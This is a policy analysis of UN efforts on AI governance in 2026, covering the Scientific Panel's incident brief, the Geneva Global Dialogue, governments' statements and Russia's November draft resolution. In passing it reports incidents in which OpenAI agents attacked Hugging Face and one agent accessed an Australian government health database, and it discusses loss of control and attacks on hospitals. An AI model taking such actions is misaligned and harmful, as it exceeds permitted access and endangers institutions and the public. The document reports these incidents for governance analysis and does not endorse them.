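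Reports would have to reach governments and the operators of hospitals or power grids quickly and through a secure channel, because publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help other attackers. Someone would then have to find out why the incident happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and wants the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

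The Panel could do a good job of comparing incidents from many companies and explaining the pattern to governments that lack their own experts. It does not have the staff or the authority to do the rest of this work.

### Reception at the United Nations

The Panel timed the brief for the General Assembly's high-level week, when presidents and ministers gather in New York. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, two days after the brief appeared, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke there.

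Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for sharing threats. Both requests fit the brief closely, and Altman's is notable because his company's agents had caused the incident. Bengio also called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The Panel could not have put that in its brief. Its members may hold such views, but Bengio's call gives a government that opposes licensing an easy excuse to treat the Panel's science as a campaign for it.

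The governments' replies drew less on the brief. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Council meeting, summarises the positions of France, China, Britain, the United States and Russia but does not mention any of them citing the brief. France wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain wanted more transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents. Russia thought each state should decide on its own controls. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

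Two days after reading a paper is too soon to expect governments to adopt a reporting system. The brief may have informed speeches that did not name it, and it gave diplomats without technical staff a free explanation of a complicated event. But the practical steps that week happened elsewhere. The United States and China made their own narrow deal on AI incidents, and Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

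At the end of September, the Panel's website listed no other thematic brief, so those it had planned in July had yet to appear.

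## The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. OpenAI's agents set up their message board the day after the meeting closed, too late for delegates to discuss it there.

### From the launch to four themes

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. Axios (2025) described that event as the first Global Dialogue, but it was closer to an opening ceremony, since the Panel had no members yet and there was no report to discuss. Guterres said he wanted countries to align their rules to help build safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United States had come out against the project at a Security Council debate the day before, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science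 and Technology Policy, told the UN that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN, prepared and chaired the Geneva meeting. In April, López told reporters that the process was meant to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

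The Co-Chairs consulted governments and other groups for six months from January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that governments were the only group whose replies ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. Only governments negotiate UN texts, so this is a bad sign for getting frontier risk into one.

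From the seven subjects in resolution 79/325, the Co-Chairs made four themes:

- the opportunities and the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- AI divides, including capacity-building and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national rules
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

Safety therefore shared a session with regulatory compatibility. Human oversight, the other subject close to loss of control, went into the session on human rights. The plan in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts open models under AI divides, which made sense for developing countries that want models they can adapt. But it also meant that the release of model weights, which nobody can undo, was on the agenda as a question of access, not safety.

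Two thematic co-chairs, rather than the Co-Chairs, ran each of these sessions. The Co-Chairs had invited governments and other participants to volunteer for the role, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

### Two days at Palexpo

The timetable was tight. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists 70 minutes for the opening ceremony, an hour for the Panel and two hours for governments on the first morning. The sessions on implications and on AI divides ran at the same time that afternoon, so a one-person delegation could attend only one. The other two themes followed on Tuesday morning. Governments then had another hour and a half before the thematic co-chairs reported back at the closing plenary.

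Secretary-General Guterres opened the Dialogue before most of the UN's members and named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He spent more of the speech on children and called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. He also asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.

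The Panel's two Co-Chairs and a speaker from each of its seven working groups then presented the report. Bengio told the governments that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, and that the present path was "seriously dangerous". He said that making recommendations would be the delegates' role, since the Panel could not make them. Ressa reminded ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit these systems.

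The third theme produced the most useful discussion for frontier risk. Its co-chairs had two minutes each to report back in the closing sessions, which are transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Minister Bogantes of Costa Rica listed shared evaluation methods and incident reporting mechanisms among the ways countries could learn from failures. The other co-chair wanted to connect the Panel's evidence with the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes. She also passed on a suggestion to align the Panel's seven working groups with the Dialogue's four themes, so that the scientists' findings would reach the right session. This would take almost no effort and would help, because in 2026 the Panel's findings on cyberattacks and loss of control had no obvious session.

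The Dialogue also overlapped with two other events. The International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit ran in Geneva from 7 to 10 July, and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, on digital development, ran from 6 to 10 July. The overlap brought in people who would not have travelled for a two-day UN meeting. It also placed the Dialogue among events about using AI. Some of the practical work on tests took place at AI for Good. Tanner and colleagues mention a workshop there on benchmarks and a Chinese institute's call for organisations worldwide to pool their means of evaluating models.

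Several leaders of large AI companies also had a separate forum, the new AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and heads of state. The commission held its first meeting on 8 July and chose as its priority the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

### How many people came

Published figures for the meeting range from 1,500 to 4,200, mostly because they measure different things. The 1,500 is the number of written submissions before the meeting. In his closing speech, Tammsaar said 4,200 participants had registered, from 1,800 entities and nearly 170 member states. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* presents all 4,200 as having attended.

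CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower numbers: more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Most likely, about 4,200 people registered and a little over 3,000 took part. The country counts probably differ because people from companies or universities can attend from countries whose governments sent no delegation.

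Guterres told the hall that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but 163 delegations attended, so at least 30 member states were missing. The Dialogue still attracted far more governments than any AI summit had.

### What governments said

A sample of twelve statements gives an idea of what governments wanted to talk about. The statements came from the Group of 77 and China, the European Union, China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India, Russia, Singapore, Rwanda, Bahrain and the Maldives. The table counts a subject if the speaker raised it even in one phrase.

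| Subject | Statements, out of 12 | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0 | – |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | – |
| Risk thresholds for AI models | 0 | – |
| Testing or evaluating AI systems | 2 | Germany, Singapore |
| Incident reporting | 0 | – |
| Access or capacity | 12 | All |
| Human rights | 2 | European Union, India |

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The organisers had titled the governments' segment "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", which did little to encourage speeches about catastrophe, and each speaker had only a few minutes. China's entry relies on its foreign ministry's account of a speech in the session on AI divides, where its ambassador would naturally have talked about capacity. But speakers could depart from the title, as Germany and Singapore did. None of the 18 other speakers in Tuesday's governmental segment raised risk thresholds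 for models or incident reporting either.

At the Dialogue, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted AI to "remain a tool in human hands" and announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, described work with international standards bodies on a common method for testing generative AI. Bahrain is leading exploratory work on a possible global AI treaty, which would cover the governance of AI-related risks.

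The European Union's written text, in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), comes closest to incident sharing. It states that recent developments in frontier AI "have highlighted the importance of timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". The automatic transcript of the speech by Roberto Viola of the European Commission does not include that sentence or a warning about a race to the bottom. Viola was probably shortening the text to fit the time. If so, the passages on frontier AI's dangers were among the parts he was willing to cut, though he kept a line about criminals damaging power grids.

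The British speech is the most surprising, because Britain had started the AI summits to discuss frontier risk and was the delegation best placed to raise it in the plenary, but did not. Seema Malhotra, the minister for the Indo-Pacific, spoke about AI tools in 40 African languages and a maternal health service in Kenya. She mentioned risks once, when she said that the Panel could give all countries a shared understanding of them. Perhaps Britain thought that a UN meeting was the wrong place for its concerns about frontier AI, or that developing countries would listen more readily to a partner that offered them something.

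The Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, technology transfer and fair access to data. It recognised the importance of safe AI and human oversight, but said countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice. This is a reasonable point even if one cares only about frontier risk, because a government without engineers cannot run a test or understand an incident report.

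China also stressed capacity. According to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jia wanted the UN to be the main channel for this work. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides.

The United States took part, despite what Kratsios had said in September. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in his office, which Tanner and colleagues describe as working-level participation. Strickland talked about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. On security, she said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach agile enough for new challenges. She hoped the spread of American AI to partner countries would be an occasion for bilateral diplomacy. In the transcript, she does not repeat the attack on global governance or offer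 the UN any role. Her speech breaks off partway through an invitation to join the United States, apparently because her time had run out.

Outside the sample, two European governments went further in the closing plenary. Austria's representative wanted a binding global framework, arguing that "good intentions do not stop harm". Romania's representative wanted restraint where the destructive potential of AI is greatest, and welcomed the talks between the leading AI powers.

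Most of the frank discussion of frontier risk came from people who did not represent a government. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that governance had fallen behind over the past year, and that risks were growing in cybersecurity and would later grow in biology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that companies were using AI to develop AI faster and could lose control of it.

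Tallinn also answered governments that saw safety as an issue for rich countries. He argued that countries without the expertise to assess advanced AI have no say in how others govern it, even though the risks cross their borders. On that view, closing the AI divide and governing the risks belong on the same agenda. The argument would have carried more weight from a minister, but it was probably the best one anyone made in Geneva for putting frontier risk before 193 governments.

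### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar wrote the summary of the meeting themselves, as resolution 79/325 provides. They identify four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. First, AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, lasting divides in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation. Third, everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

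These four areas cover safety only in the general reference to risks and the protection of children. They do not mention frontier AI, tests, thresholds or incidents. One of the four official sessions had produced proposals for shared evaluation methods and incident reporting, but the Co-Chairs did not include them among the areas of convergence. That may accurately reflect the discussion. If hardly any minister mentioned incident reporting in the plenary, the Co-Chairs could not honestly claim that states were converging on it.

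The summary contains no commitment in the four areas either. The Co-Chairs could not have made one on behalf of states, because states do not negotiate the summary. Some reports gave a different impression. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, attributes that call to the conference as a whole, but delegations had not adopted any text that made it.

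The meeting did produce practical results, nearly all of them on building AI capacity. UN agencies presented an enlarged online guide to more than 1,000 of their AI projects, with a new page on training and fellowships. More than 20 states had nominated centres for an AI capacity-building network, which reported that its members had drawn up a framework for working together. Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. A government that wants to train its regulators can now look for training in the guide and ask other governments for help through the network.

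Geneva produced no documents on frontier risk comparable to those that followed Seoul. The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds came to nothing, but many of the companies published their safety frameworks, which outsiders can read and criticise.

Guterres's child safety pledge comes closest in form. Its first rule is that no company should deploy a system that children can use unless the system has child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. The oversight requirement makes the pledge stricter in one respect than the Seoul commitments, which did not appoint anyone to check compliance. A pledge on dangerous capabilities could follow the same pattern, but Guterres did not propose one.

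### Access as common ground

Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked through the published statements for something that states could build on. Their post *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, argues that a real dialogue needs some minimum shared understanding of the problem, and that without it people are only giving monologues at the same time.

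The three scholars think that human rights cannot supply that understanding. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay spoke of AI grounded in international human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights in their statements. The scholars think basic principles of governance cannot supply it either. Many delegations asked for some coordination of rules, but they said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. The scholars conclude that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the one theme that suits the UN's development work and could lead to actual commitments.

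The sample supports them on access, which all twelve speakers raised. Their evidence on human rights is weaker, because leaving a subject out of a short speech is different from opposing it. Britain and Germany, which are not seen as opponents of human rights, did not mention them either. India, Indonesia and Mozambique, all members of the Group of 77, did. Uruguay read out the bloc's statement, which does not mention human rights, but included them when it spoke for itself. The bloc's omission may reflect what 134 countries could agree to put in a joint text more than what each of them believes.

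Countries may also agree less about access than they appear to. The Group of 77 and China wants financing and technology transfer. Strickland offered American products to partner countries. Jia defended each country's freedom to buy from whomever it likes. Russia's deputy minister complained that the main developers sometimes restrict access, and offered to share Russia's experience and work on joint projects. They could all sign a statement supporting access, but they would disagree over who should pay and whose technology to use.

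For frontier risk, the most promising part of the scholars' idea is setting conditions on access. A country that receives an advanced model could ask for its test results, or for a warning when the developer finds a serious fault. Many governments might want those terms for their own protection, even if they have no view on loss of control. Nobody in the sample proposed this, though, and without such conditions, cheaper access to powerful models would somewhat increase the risk of misuse.

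Others think a first meeting should be judged by who attended, not by its results. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said the UN's great advantage was the legitimacy that comes from its universality. At a discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, more than one participant called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Several were optimistic on balance, partly because the Panel's report had broadened the UN's focus beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract and the way ahead unclear.

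At the Geneva dialogue, governments that had never attended an AI summit heard Bengio explain the dangers in person and could put their own case to the United States, China and Microsoft. If these governments are ever to accept common rules on frontier AI, they will want to have taken part from the beginning.

However, some who wanted to attend or speak could not. The Co-Chairs apologised to governments that had waited to speak but did not get a turn before time ran out. Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub, an African organisation that works on law and technology, reported from the human rights session that some participants had missed the meeting because they could not get through Switzerland's visa process. She said attending cost an African participant €2,500 on average, compared with €200 for some others. In April, the Group of 77 and China had asked the organisers to help with travel.

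The Bletchley Park summit was also a first meeting, and it led to a science report and an agreement on testing. But far fewer governments attended, and its host had put frontier risk at the top of the agenda.

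## How discussion could become an agreed text

States did not negotiate the summary of the Geneva Dialogue, so none of them has to stand by it. General Assembly resolution 79/325 gives them one occasion to agree on a text of their own. Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The result then goes to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue.

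### From the second Dialogue to the Compact review

The President of the General Assembly appointed the new Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

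The Assembly scheduled the Compact review for its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year, so the review can't coincide with the second Dialogue, though Tanner and colleagues write that it will. States will have at least four months between the two, and possibly more than a year.

Paragraph 8 sets no deadline for the common understandings. The third revision would have required states to adopt a text before the review, based on the summaries of the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. Under the final text, Williams and Cha could start the talks early and announce a result in May, or start them after the Dialogue. An early start would leave more time to settle disputes, but governments would be negotiating before they had read the Panel's new report.

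States also changed who runs the talks. In the fourth revision, the diplomats leading the Compact review would have negotiated a declaration that companies and other groups could endorse. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls replacing this plan the most significant change in the final text. Two ambassadors will now broker the common understandings, and other people will probably decide what to do with them. The Assembly calls the common understandings only "an input" to the review, so states could agree on a sentence in the talks and then leave it out of the review.

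The table shows what each text on this route would commit states to.

| Text | When | Who decides the wording | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's annual report | In time for May 2027 | The Panel's members | None |
| Co-Chairs' summary | After the May 2027 Dialogue | Williams and Cha | None |
| Common understandings | No fixed date, but before the review ends | Governments, in talks led by Williams and Cha | A political promise at most |
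| Outcome of the Compact review | Between September 2027 and September 2028 | Governments, in the General Assembly | A recommendation to states |
| Decision on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue | During the review | Governments, in the General Assembly | Binding within the UN |

None of these texts could oblige a state to act on a dangerous AI system. The Compact is part of the Pact for the Future, which Just Security's *AI at UNGA79* describes as a non-binding agreement. Agreed wording is still useful, because diplomats reuse it to avoid repeating an argument, and a government that has accepted it finds it awkward to call the idea illegitimate a year later.

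Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" also decide during the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Because that decision is optional and the resolution sets no expiry date for either body, on the most natural reading both continue if states do nothing. The Assembly would still have to appoint new Panel members by February 2029. Opponents are unlikely to find the majority they would need to close the two bodies, since the Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to appoint the Panel's members over American objections.

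States are more likely to keep the Panel and the Dialogue and rewrite their terms. A majority could give governments a say over the Panel's reports, as the Group of 77 and China wanted in 2025, or add more development tasks. It could also add a line on incidents or tests, which the current terms don't mention.

### Russia's draft and the vote of November 2026

Without waiting for the consultations, Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee in November 2026 to approve a resolution about the two bodies. The committee deals with economic and financial questions and includes all 193 member states. It approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release.

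Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure looks more likely because it means 183 states took part, which is in line with the totals of 183 and 184 in two other votes that EconoTimes reports from the same set of texts. The difference doesn't affect the result, since abstentions don't count towards a majority.

The committee must have voted on 24 November, although EconoTimes gives the 25th, the date of the UN's press release. The Russian state news site Vesti reported the result at 06:31 Moscow time on the 25th, when it was 22:31 on the 24th in New York.

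The draft has 13 paragraphs and covers only non-military AI. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, it is meant to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and confirm that states support them. It affirms that the UN has a central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It also stresses the needs of developing countries, including stronger technological capacity, a narrower digital divide, and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, adds that the draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

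The draft supports technology transfer, in which those who have a technology share equipment, licences or know-how with countries that lack it. Developing countries have asked for this for decades, but companies that own the technology usually want to set the terms themselves. The draft also calls for stronger digital sovereignty, which broadly means a state's control over the technology and data it depends on. Governments use the phrase to mean different things, including freedom to choose between American and Chinese suppliers and freedom to control what citizens do online. A state could support the first and have good reason to worry about the second.

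None of the published accounts of the draft mentions loss of control, incidents, thresholds or tests.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the committee that his delegation had tried to address other states' concerns. According to RAPSI, those states had complained that the draft created parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the Geneva summary and overemphasized open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most contentious provisions and kept the focus on development.

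The opponents still objected. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed the substance. EconoTimes doesn't name the process, but Ireland most likely meant the Compact review. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. This is true but a little circular, because the United Kingdom was one of the countries withholding consensus.

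The United States objected to the substance of the draft, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. This was probably at least partly a reference to open-source AI. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

Chumakov rejected the procedural explanations. The newspaper Kommersant reported that he told Russian media Western states were using pretexts to delay important decisions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him as saying that this was clearest in the talks on technology sharing and development aid. He also said that some countries did not want a text expressing concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology, but that Russia had not set out to split the consensus on AI.

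Some of the draft's supporters had reservations too. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating, using and setting the rules for AI. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries have no secure funding to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, while Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

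The vote is weak evidence of governments' views on frontier risk, because a government could support or oppose this draft whether or not it wants strict rules for dangerous models. Some governments may also have opposed the draft because Russia sponsored it. European governments have been reluctant to support Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine.

Consensus on the panel and the dialogue appears to have weakened. In August 2025, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took the adoption of resolution 79/325 without a vote as a sign of broad international support (*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). Fifteen months later, 57 states voted against a text meant to confirm that support.

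States were voting on nearly everything that week, so a recorded vote by itself would not prove much. Twelve of the 13 texts in EconoTimes's account went to a vote, and *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports nine more votes on another 12 texts. The number of opponents is more unusual, since only three states voted against a draft on trade and development, which won 134 votes, and only three opposed one on sand and dust storms.

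Opposition also came from outside the West. Russia could not win the support of the whole Group of 77 and China, even on the group's favourite subject. The group has asked for much of what the draft contains, yet more than 50 of its 134 members did not vote for it.

The Irish and Mexican statements can be read more hopefully, because both countries wanted to protect processes that states had already agreed on. At least some of the disagreement was therefore over who should write the next text and when. The vote will still make Williams and Cha's job harder. Russia can now cite a majority-backed text on technology transfer and digital sovereignty, and the states that voted against it will answer that they never accepted the wording.

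The draft still has to go to the full Assembly. The Assembly planned to consider it in December 2026 and had apparently not voted by 5 December. The same 193 states vote there, so the draft will probably pass, though perhaps not on time. At the previous session, procedural objections forced the Assembly to postpone many texts from another committee, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

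### How a proposal on incidents would fare

Suppose France and a few developing countries wanted a rule requiring each government to notify all the others within 72 hours of learning that people had seriously lost control of a civilian AI system on its territory. The wording is hypothetical, but the idea is close to what Bengio and Sam Altman requested at the Security Council in September 2026.

The Panel could help with the wording, since it already defined loss of control in its September brief. Its 2027 report could apply that definition to several incidents and show which ones a 72-hour rule would have covered, and no government could delete that analysis. But the Panel can't recommend the rule, and its members might prefer to write about something else.

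Williams and Cha would then decide whether to put incidents on the agenda in May. They could give the subject its own session or include it in a general discussion of safe AI, where it might get ten minutes. Cha's government knows the subject because South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which states first mentioned monitoring safety incidents, but it has recently emphasized sharing AI's benefits. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that President Lee Jae Myung proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" and a hub to give every country the basic benefits of AI.

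At the Dialogue, the sponsors would mainly need other governments to raise incident reporting, which hardly any did in Geneva. If 30 ministers asked for it in New York, the Co-Chairs could say so in their summary, and no objecting government could remove the sentence. An opponent could still argue in the next round that the summary is not binding. The complaints about selective quotation in Russia's draft suggest that states are already wary of turning a summary into negotiated text.

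The consultations on common understandings would be the hardest step. The resolution asks governments to "agree" but sets no voting rule, and diplomats do not normally vote in such consultations. If one government refused to accept a sentence, Williams and Cha would have to soften it, drop it or finish without agreement.

The United States could well be that government, given its objections to common understandings in 2025 and to global governance since. But it has also made its own deal with China on AI incidents, as the Center on International Cooperation reports, so it doesn't object in principle to sharing such information. It might accept a voluntary arrangement that let each government decide what to report.

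Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls and could insist on keeping that freedom. China would probably be easier to persuade if the text promised help for developing countries, but it would also have reasons to protect information about its companies. Any government might want an exception for national security.

Developing countries could improve the proposal or give it up in exchange for other concessions. Pakistan, for example, supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. A government with that fear might suspect that rich countries would use incident reports to justify withholding advanced models. In response, the sponsors could promise every country the reports and technical help to understand them. A ministry with no AI engineers has more to gain from these reports than one with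 its own testing institute.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which governments would negotiate a roadmap that combined a common framework for evaluating frontier models with fairer access to AI. A rule on incidents would fit easily into this roadmap, but every addition gives someone another reason to object. The Center also describes the Dialogue's mandate as building a coherent system of governance, which is too much to expect of a discussion forum.

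Under consensus, the sponsors might end up with a sentence encouraging states to share information on significant AI incidents, voluntarily and in line with national law. It would omit the 72-hour deadline and probably the phrase "loss of control." It would still be useful, because states would have accepted for the first time in a UN text on AI governance that incidents concern them all. The sponsors could then ask for a shared definition and a list of officials to call, neither of which requires states to reveal secrets.

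That sentence would still have to get through the Compact review, where it would compete with internet access, data, online safety and the Compact's other subjects. A country that had kept quiet in the consultations could try to remove it then. The sponsors could also use the review to ask for more, for instance that states have the Panel collect incident reports.

If consensus failed, any member state could put the original proposal to the Assembly as a resolution, much as Russia did with its draft. Most Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the votes cast for or against. If the votes split as they did on Russia's draft in November, when 79 of the 136 votes cast were in favor, the proposal would pass with its deadline and definition intact and the support of 41% of the UN's members. But recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds. An opponent could argue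 that this rule applies, perhaps citing the Security Council's meeting on the subject, and the Assembly would decide the question by simple majority. If the opponent won, the sponsors would need 91 of 136 votes, 12 more than Russia's draft received.

Even a large majority could not make the rule binding. That would require a treaty, such as the UN convention on AI that Türkiye's President Erdoğan called for in September. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, so the United States or China could avoid being bound by refusing to join.

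This matters because the governments that host the leading developers have the most to report. If the United States had voted against the rule and ignored it, other countries would have had no official warning from Washington about the attack on Hugging Face.

They could still have learned something from the victims. Australia's prime minister did not need American permission to disclose that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database. The sponsors could extend the rule to incidents that a government discovers in its own systems, wherever the AI came from. A majority could adopt this version and begin using it without the United States. Participating countries would then have a better chance of recognising the same attack when it reached them, but the rule would not cover a failure that a company had contained inside its own laboratory.

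## The United States, China and coordination outside the UN

The United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). An agreement on frontier risk would do little without both of them. China wants the UN to do more on AI than the United States does, which wants its role reduced, but the two governments made their practical arrangements on AI incidents directly with each other.

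### American policy toward the UN bodies

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but objected to any "undue influence" by global bodies. CSIS reports that the United States opposed the Dialogue a month later at a Security Council debate. On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations counted 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

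Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission to the UN, argued that the Panel and the Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", she said, the Associated Press reported, adding that authoritarian regimes might influence those bodies. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

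The mandate argument is weak against these two bodies. The Panel can't make recommendations and the Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, so neither could regulate an American company. The United States had itself led a General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024. Peace and security, which Lovelace counted among the UN's core missions, could easily cover an AI agent that attacks hospitals in another country.

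The sovereignty argument is better, because governments sometimes copy non-binding UN language into their own laws, and the Group of 77 and China tried in 2025 to place a plenary of governments above the scientists. The complaint about selection is also partly fair, since the UN has never explained how its reviewers weighed expertise against geography.

It isn't clear why the United States joined the consensus in August but not in February, since its reasoning had barely changed. But in August there was no list of members to object to, and a state that joins a consensus can easily put its reservations on the record. Lovelace's objection to the Panel "as currently constituted" suggests that the list of members was part of the problem, although she did not describe a panel that her government would accept.

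Unlike the United States, its allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, AP reports, as did Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. But many of these governments sided with the United States in November 2026, voting against Russia's draft on the two bodies. They seem willing to support independent scientists at the UN but not to let Russia write the next text, whereas the United States doubts that the UN should do this work at all.

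Even so, the United States has not boycotted the UN process. It sent an official to Geneva in July 2026 and Michael Kratsios of the White House to the Security Council in September, and both times it promoted voluntary arrangements and American technology. For now, it probably wants the UN only as a place to present its approach and to make sure that nobody adopts a different one.

The United States has gone further on frontier risk at home. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out compulsory licences and does not mention testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, agreed in May to evaluate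 models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It had reached similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

The classified process is the closest thing the American government has to a frontier threshold, but it is almost useless for coordination because other governments can't align their own thresholds with one they aren't allowed to see.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the initiative had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Both agreements matter for the UN because they give governments another reason to stay close to Washington, although neither is about frontier risk. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would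 keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

Countries have joined Pax Silica without leaving the UN process. Costa Rica, which helped broker resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue, joined Pax Silica in June.

### China's support for a central UN role

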